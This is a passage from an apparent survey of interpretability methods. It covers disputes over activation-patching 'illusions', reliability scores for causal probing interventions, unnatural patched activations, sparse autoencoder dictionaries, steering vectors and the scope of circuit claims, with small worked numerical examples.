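They also proved that each of these patches corresponds to a rank-one edit of the MLP's output matrix W, which replaces W with W + abᵀ for two vectors a and b. Researchers use edits of this form to change the facts a model recalls. In layers 20 to 35, an existing editing method closely matched an intervention on a single direction, and that intervention also failed without its null-space part. This could explain an earlier finding that fact editing works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. An edit that makes the model answer "Rome"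 instead of "Paris" does not show where the model stored "Paris", though that may not matter to someone who only wants the new answer.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the cases Makelov et al. describe as ordinary facts about distributed representations, since activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next matrix's output.

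They first apply the null-space test to coordinate e, which everyone accepts as the real route in the small network. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of e along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only this part from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains. By this test, e would also count as an illusion.

The arithmetic reveals a slightly different problem with the example from the one Wu and colleagues describe. The same calculation leaves the disputed direction with 40% of the effect, more than e keeps. If we rescale the remaining part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep 100%, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here it removes the illusion. The small network therefore cannot show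 how well the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix responds to 768 dimensions.

They object to the GPT-2 evidence because only 4.2% of predictions flipped, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. DAS had reached about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also point out that the logit measure can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about 50% even though the model's choice stays the same.

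Percentages can mislead, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction would be about 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share the signal, and that three with an effect this large would reliably change the answer.

The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. DAS may have found a way to produce the other prompt's answer without finding a general representation of location. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a conference version of the original paper, acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset. Geiger is an author of both that version and the reply.

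The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, DAS directions in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of predictions, while those in the MLP flipped 4%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. The two groups still disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect inside a component that carries so little of the information.

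Another interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel. In the small network, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 2, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 2. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, especially since they found a direction even with random weights. They also acknowledge that their conclusion depends on treating MLPs and the residual stream as separate units. If we rotate the three coordinates of the small network, the disputed direction can take over the role of e.

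The dispute is still about more than words. A researcher who reported that GPT-2 gets the information about which name came first from its layer 8 MLP would wrongly predict the effect of replacing that MLP's whole activation.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention can also use the right route and still change too little or too much. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure these two failures separately. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged.

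To measure both, they train validation probes on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. Let δ be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. With two labels, this is just the difference in the probability of one label. For an intervention that gives a property a new value,

completeness = 1 − δ(probabilities after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities after, probabilities before) / m

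Completeness concerns the targeted property, while selectivity concerns another property. For interventions that change a property to a new value, the goal assigns probability 1 to that value. For interventions that remove a property, the goal is equal probability for every label, and Canby and colleagues rescale completeness to run from 0 to 1. The quantity m is the largest possible distance from the starting probabilities.

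Suppose a researcher tries to make "boy" plural. Afterwards, the validation probe gives the plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probe for "keys" gave the plural a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.5 after it. Since m is 0.8, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.625 / (0.9 + 0.625) ≈ 0.74

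An intervention that does nothing would be perfectly selective, but its reliability would be near zero.

One study tested six methods on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. Each method was meant to change the grammatical number of the subject without affecting the number of a different noun just before the verb. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives a reason to expect this tradeoff: a more powerful intervention may change the target more fully but also do more damage to other properties.

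Methods that gave the property a new value were more reliable than methods that removed it, including the one used in amnesic probing. Nonlinear methods did better in the early and middle layers, and linear methods did better in the later layers. More reliable interventions also had a greater effect on BERT's choice of verb, so a small effect may mean only that the intervention did not change the property enough.

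*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports that a new method, HDMI, had perfect completeness and was more reliable than three older methods, except in one suite of grammatical tests where an older method was more selective. The trade-off may therefore be less severe than the BERT results suggest, at least for simple grammatical properties.

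Both scores still come from probes, so they measure what can be decoded after an intervention, which the model may not use. In the small copying network, c + d and e have the same value on every ordinary input, so a validation probe trained on such inputs could rely on either. After the disputed patch, a probe that relied on c + d would output the new x and give perfect completeness, while a probe that relied on e would still output the old x. Selectivity also covers only the properties that the researcher thought to test, and the BERT experiment tested only one.

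### Activations that the model never produces

The patched state (0, 1, −1) does not occur on any ordinary input to the copying network. Larger models have the same problem. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the region of natural activations unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

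Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations in practice: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching with a version of DAS. They measured the distance between each original vector and its altered version, and compared the two sets of vectors using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the earth mover's distance was greater than that between two samples of natural activations. They caution that this alone does not invalidate any result obtained with these methods.

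#### When the difference matters

If a change lies in the null space of the next matrix, the matrix gives the same output as before, however unusual the activation is. A change outside the null space can also be harmless, for example when later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is positive. Patching in a 2 in place of a 5 may then create a combination of values that no prompt produces, but the rest of the computation stays the same.

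Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change may not affect the final answer but still alter an intermediate layer, which matters to a researcher who wants to describe that layer.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how an unnatural activation can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. The network has four input coordinates and three hidden units, and it chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. Each class has two natural inputs:

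- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to each B input has the following results:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
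| Second B, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both altered inputs as A. It does so for the first only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input but responds here because the input's fourth coordinate has fallen from 0 to −0.5, a value that never occurs naturally. The second is classified through unit 1, just as the first A is. If an experiment recorded only the network's classification, both would count as successes.

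Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. The altered first B still counts as A while the context value is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it counts as C, although no natural input does in that range. To rule out such hidden changes completely, a researcher would have to test every context.

#### Keeping activations closer to natural ones

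As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations with the values that the patched vector should represent. If the patch should represent "plural subject, singular neighbour", for example, they average activations from sentences with that combination. The penalty grows as the patched vector moves away from this average in distance or angle.

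On a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic task, training with only a version of the penalty lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes absent from training, where greater divergence during training predicted lower accuracy and accounted for 73% of the variance.

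Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy reduces the risk but does not remove it. An average of natural activations may itself be unnatural. In their small network, the average of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three hidden units output 0 for it, so the network would not classify it as A. A researcher should also compare the later units that respond to a patch with those that respond to ordinary inputs.

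### Features from a sparse autoencoder

So far the researcher has chosen a concept and looked for its direction. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round and learns a dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₙ, from the activations. For an activation h,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector and most of the strengths fᵢ are 0 on any one input. Many researchers hoped that these features would be the model's own basic units. If so, every sufficiently large dictionary should contain the same ones.

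Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (about 43%) had no close match in a dictionary of 768, though the exact count depends on the cut-off for a close match, which was a cosine similarity of 0.7. One of these unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary also tended to improve its reconstructions, so they held information that it had missed.

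A larger dictionary can combine a smaller one's features as well as add missing ones. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a large dictionary may contain a single feature for "blue square" where a small one uses separate features for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features did not break down cleanly.

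These results do not invalidate a measured feature effect. If subtracting fᵢdᵢ from an activation lowers a logit by 3, that remains true whatever other dictionaries contain. The dictionary does affect what the researcher can conclude about concepts. Suppose that one coordinate records "blue", another records "square", and a logit equals three times the first. For a blue square, both coordinates are 1:

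| Dictionary | Feature removed | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Blue (1, 0) | −3 |
| Small | Square (0, 1) | 0 |
| Large | Blue square (1, 1) | −3 |

All three measurements are correct, but a researcher with only the large dictionary might conclude that the model uses the concept "blue square", when the logit depends only on colour. Testing a blue circle would reveal the mistake, because the logit would still be 3 even though the "blue square" feature was inactive.

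A dictionary's lack of a feature for a concept is also weak evidence that the model does not use that concept. The smaller GPT-2 dictionary has no feature for "make sure", but the model's activations still carry that information. It is spread over other features or left in the reconstruction error, h minus its approximation. A researcher who replaces h with the approximation before removing a feature also discards this error, and so measures the feature's effect in an already altered model. Subtracting only fᵢdᵢ from the original h keeps the error in place.

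Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and none of the largest dictionaries, so they can't rule out that a different method would find a unique set of units. Until one does, they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. An effect that appears under similar descriptions at several sizes is better evidence for a concept than one that depends on a single dictionary, although all the dictionaries could miss the same thing.

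## Scope: what an intervention result supports beyond the tested prompts

When researchers overwrite an activation, they learn how the output changes for that model, prompt and replacement value. They usually claim more, for example that the component has the same function on other prompts or that it is the mechanism behind a behaviour. Whether the experiment supports the broader claim depends on what else could have produced the same result.

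Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things when they make a causal claim:

- the estimand, or the exact quantity they want to know;
- the intervention class, which is the kinds of change to the network that would measure it;
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

The evidence identifies an answer only if every explanation in the equivalence class gives the same one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, overwriting an activation can distinguish two explanations that both fit every recorded run.

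### Matching the claim to the evidence

In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, each kind of evidence fails to support a stronger claim. Activations can predict refusal even if their layer does not compute it. Overwriting them may change the refusal rate even if other mechanisms can also produce refusal, and the intervention may fail on a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). An activation value that would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt might not work on another.

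An intervention's effect on a single run is different from its average effect, and evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the other. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate on 100 prompts from 40% to 60%. It may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 50 compliant answers into refusals and 30 refusals into compliant answers. The average is the same in both cases, so finding out how often the intervention backfires requires checking the prompts individually.

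Small choices of wording can also make a claim sound broader. For example, "the circuit" may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. Joshi and colleagues judged 53.5% of claims open to too strong a reading. That share falls to 47.0% if we don't count claims flagged only for such wording or for a conventional verb.

### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

Joshi and colleagues base their doubts about counterfactual claims on Pearl's three-step procedure. They apply it to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking what the model would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in".

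1. Abduction: infer from the observed run the background factors that produced it.
2. Action: set the layer 5 activations to their Colosseum values.
3. Prediction: work out the new output with the background factors unchanged.

They argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two need.

In a network, however, the background factors are the prompt and any random numbers used to choose the words, and the structural model is the network's own computation. A researcher who has the prompt, the random numbers and the weights doesn't need to infer anything in the first step, and the third step is an ordinary run of the network, so the Eiffel Tower question has an exact answer.

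The same applies to the necessity claim that "without this component, the output would have been different." Joshi and colleagues point out that this claim is incomplete until we specify what stays fixed. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, whether it is true may depend on whether the backup heads are held fixed or allowed to respond. Rerunning the model can settle either version, but the researcher has to choose which one to test.

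| Question about one recorded run | Does a rerun settle it? |
|---|---|
| Would the output have changed if h had been h̃ and later components had responded? | Yes |
| Would it have changed if h had been h̃ and the other components had kept their values? | Yes |
| Could some value of h have changed the output? | Yes, if a search finds one; a failed search leaves the question open |
| Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful? | Only if we know which activations amount to recognising harm |
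| Would the same change have altered the output on a different prompt? | No; that needs a run on the other prompt |

Even exact reruns may not tell us whether the model recognises harm. Suppose h is (0, 0) on one prompt, and the model refuses if h₁ + 2h₂ exceeds 2.5. On prompts about weapons that the model treats as harmful, h averages (2, 0), and on similar prompts about poisons it averages (1, 1). Patching in the weapons average makes h₁ + 2h₂ equal 2, so the model still complies, while patching in the poisons average makes it 3, so the model refuses. We know what each patch does, but not which of them makes the model "recognise" harm. Joshi and colleagues' doubt is justified for questions like this one, but too strong for questions about numbers.

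### From tested prompts to new ones

Even a correctly measured average can change when the mix of prompts changes. If prompts fall into types, and the effect within each type is stable, then

average effect on new prompts = Σ (share of type t among the new prompts) × (effect on type t)

Suppose that ablating a head lowers a logit difference by 4 on questions and by 0 on statements. The average drop is then 3.6 on a test set with 90% questions, but 0.4 on a new set with 10% questions. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions, which they call transportability, for using a causal effect measured in one setting to infer the effect in another. In interpretability, the usual difficulty is that nobody knows the relevant prompt types in advance.

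#### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to encourage some trait. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personas, sycophancy and similar traits. They computed each vector as

v = average of (activation at the answer that shows the trait − activation at the other answer)

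and then added λv at the last token, for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the logit difference between the two answers and fitted a line to it. The slope is the "steerability". If the logit difference rises steadily from −3 to 3 over this range, for example, the steerability is 2.

On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector pushed the model away from the trait on those questions, even though they were of the same kind as those used to compute the vector. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the trait was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although the researchers had balanced these labels. On such datasets, the vector may work partly through the format of the answer.

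They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors from the original prompts often still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the larger of the two models. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. This is inconvenient because people use steering to get behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

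*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the activation differences for individual training examples point in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the training activations for the two opposite behaviours form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can check both properties before steering, but these are correlations across behaviours, so they don't guarantee the effect on a particular prompt.

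#### Circuits

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness as the percentage of the model's performance that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that this percentage depends heavily on the ablation method. The paper lists six choices in that method, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

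The choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Mean ablation over prompts that all end with a name may preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. After zero ablation, the circuit may also have to determine that a name comes next. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a set of interventions as well as a set of prompts. This study's main finding concerns changes in the ablation, although Joshi and colleagues cite it as evidence that circuits are brittle when the prompts change.

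More recent studies have changed the prompts, with mixed results, the most encouraging of which concern subject–verb agreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models under five input conditions. Connections specific to one condition transferred broadly, with a transfer efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99 relative to a core that the matched circuits shared. Two circuits with different connections may therefore do nearly the same job, so different connections are weak evidence of different mechanisms.

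*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also reports broad transfer, with an exception. The circuit scored 83% on a sufficiency test with its main sentence template, and between 81% and 88% on most altered versions. It did not transfer when an adverb separated the verb from the noun before it. The paper suggests that the last components in the circuit may work only when the model predicts a word immediately after a noun phrase.

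Other circuits fail more widely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits transferred well in some settings, especially when only the data or only the type of answer changed. They often failed when both the beginnings of the prompts and the expected completions changed. The full models could often still do the task on these new prompts, so other parts of the network must have been contributing.

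*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found seven pairs of task variants for which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Three of these pairs, in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, differed only in whether the indirect object identification task used names or letter labels. A person would probably regard the two versions as the same task.

#### Eight heads, two tasks

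*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests a much larger prompt change. The researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, and compared them with strings with the numbers of Bs and Cs swapped. They then chose eight attention heads that carried the effect of this change on the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

The second task used ordinary English. The model read sixteen reports about two states, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to determine whether more of them supported one state than the other. The state words appeared equally often, so counting them couldn't give the answer. The intact model was right 77.2% of the time.

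| Heads set to zero | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Eight chosen on the English task | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on symbols only | 8.2 |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the effect of the chosen heads extends beyond the symbols. These figures have no bootstrap confidence intervals, but a separate experiment gave falls of 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

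It is less clear what the heads do. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the heads might weigh the evidence, or they might help write the answer regardless of the evidence. Tests with other answer words suggest that they at least partly help write the answer. Heads chosen for one pair of words removed 77% of the symbol effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". In a scan of 1,024 combinations of answer words and symbol order, a fixed set of heads passed the study's thresholds for strong reuse in only 6%, though the heads could have had weaker effects in the rest.

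### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers often report a validation metric when they should justify a causal conclusion. A validation metric, such as faithfulness, measures how well a proposed explanation fits the model's behaviour in a test. Identification also requires a reason to reject other explanations that would fit equally well.

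In the OR gate described earlier, for example, a circuit containing only A is 100% faithful, and so is a circuit containing only B. Each score is correct, but neither shows that its circuit is the mechanism.

Lin and Liu name three assumptions behind activation patching that usually go unstated. The circuit must include every causal route, patching must not activate dormant routes, and the output measure must capture the behaviour in question. Whether a study needs all three depends on its claim. For example, we need to assume that we have found every route if we call a head part of the complete circuit, but not if we only report that patching the head lowers a logit difference by 2 on certain prompts.

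They propose a rule for disclosure, based on the practice of economists, who normally explain why their data can support a causal conclusion. Authors would:

1. state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. give a test of each assumption, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it;
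5. discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

#### The audit

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to support the proposal. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. By Lin and Liu's coding, five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. In the two exceptions, Makelov et al. and Canby et al. set out to show how interventions can mislead.

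They then had two people code 30 papers, who also found no dedicated section. But these coders saw only the abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract would rarely show whether the paper has such a section, so the second result adds little to the first.

The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They think the low agreement strengthens their case, because a clear statement of assumptions would be easy to code. The low agreement could equally be due to vague coding rules or too little information in the abstracts.

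Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and accept that the audit can't show how common the problem is. Some of their coding also looks harsh. They record no test in Wang and colleagues' study that could have counted against its claims, but Wang and colleagues did run such a test when they searched for removals that make the circuit and the full model disagree. Their paper doesn't state the assumption under test, but that is easier to fix than a missing experiment.

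### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by its usefulness. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic interpretability" as one of six orientations in the field. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version that Neel Nanda and others proposed in 2025. A researcher chooses a measurable task on which success would advance a larger goal, then judges methods by how well they do on it. If a steering vector reduces harmful answers, it may not matter whether the vector represents harm or any other concept people have a word for.

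Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the chosen task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would work for the task but fail for the goal. They cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes built on sparse autoencoders that fail when the data change.

This is a good answer to anyone who extrapolates, but some uses don't require extrapolation. If a company can draw a random sample of the prompts a monitor will face, it can estimate the monitor's accuracy without knowing why the monitor works. The causal account becomes valuable when future prompts may differ from any available sample, as with new jailbreaks. Even then, it has to predict failures better than broad testing does. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing solves part of the problem, and leave it to future work to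 check whether their framework can predict failures.

### A well-scoped report

The experiment with eight heads could easily lead to the claim that "eight attention heads in Pythia-410M weigh evidence". That wording assigns the heads a function the study did not isolate, and leaves out the prompts, the intervention and the comparison. A report that keeps to the evidence might read:

A search that used only strings of symbols found eight attention heads in Pythia-410M that also influence at least one task in English. In that task, the model read sixteen short reports and answered yes or no about which of two states had more support. Setting the heads' outputs to zero at the last token lowered accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The 8.2-point drop is a total effect, because later components responded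 normally to the change, and it has no bootstrap confidence interval. The heads may process the reports, help to write "yes" or "no", or do both. If the effect disappeared when the model gave the same judgements in other words, that would be evidence against a role in processing the reports. The result does not show that these heads are the only ones involved, or that they have the same effect on other tasks or in other models.
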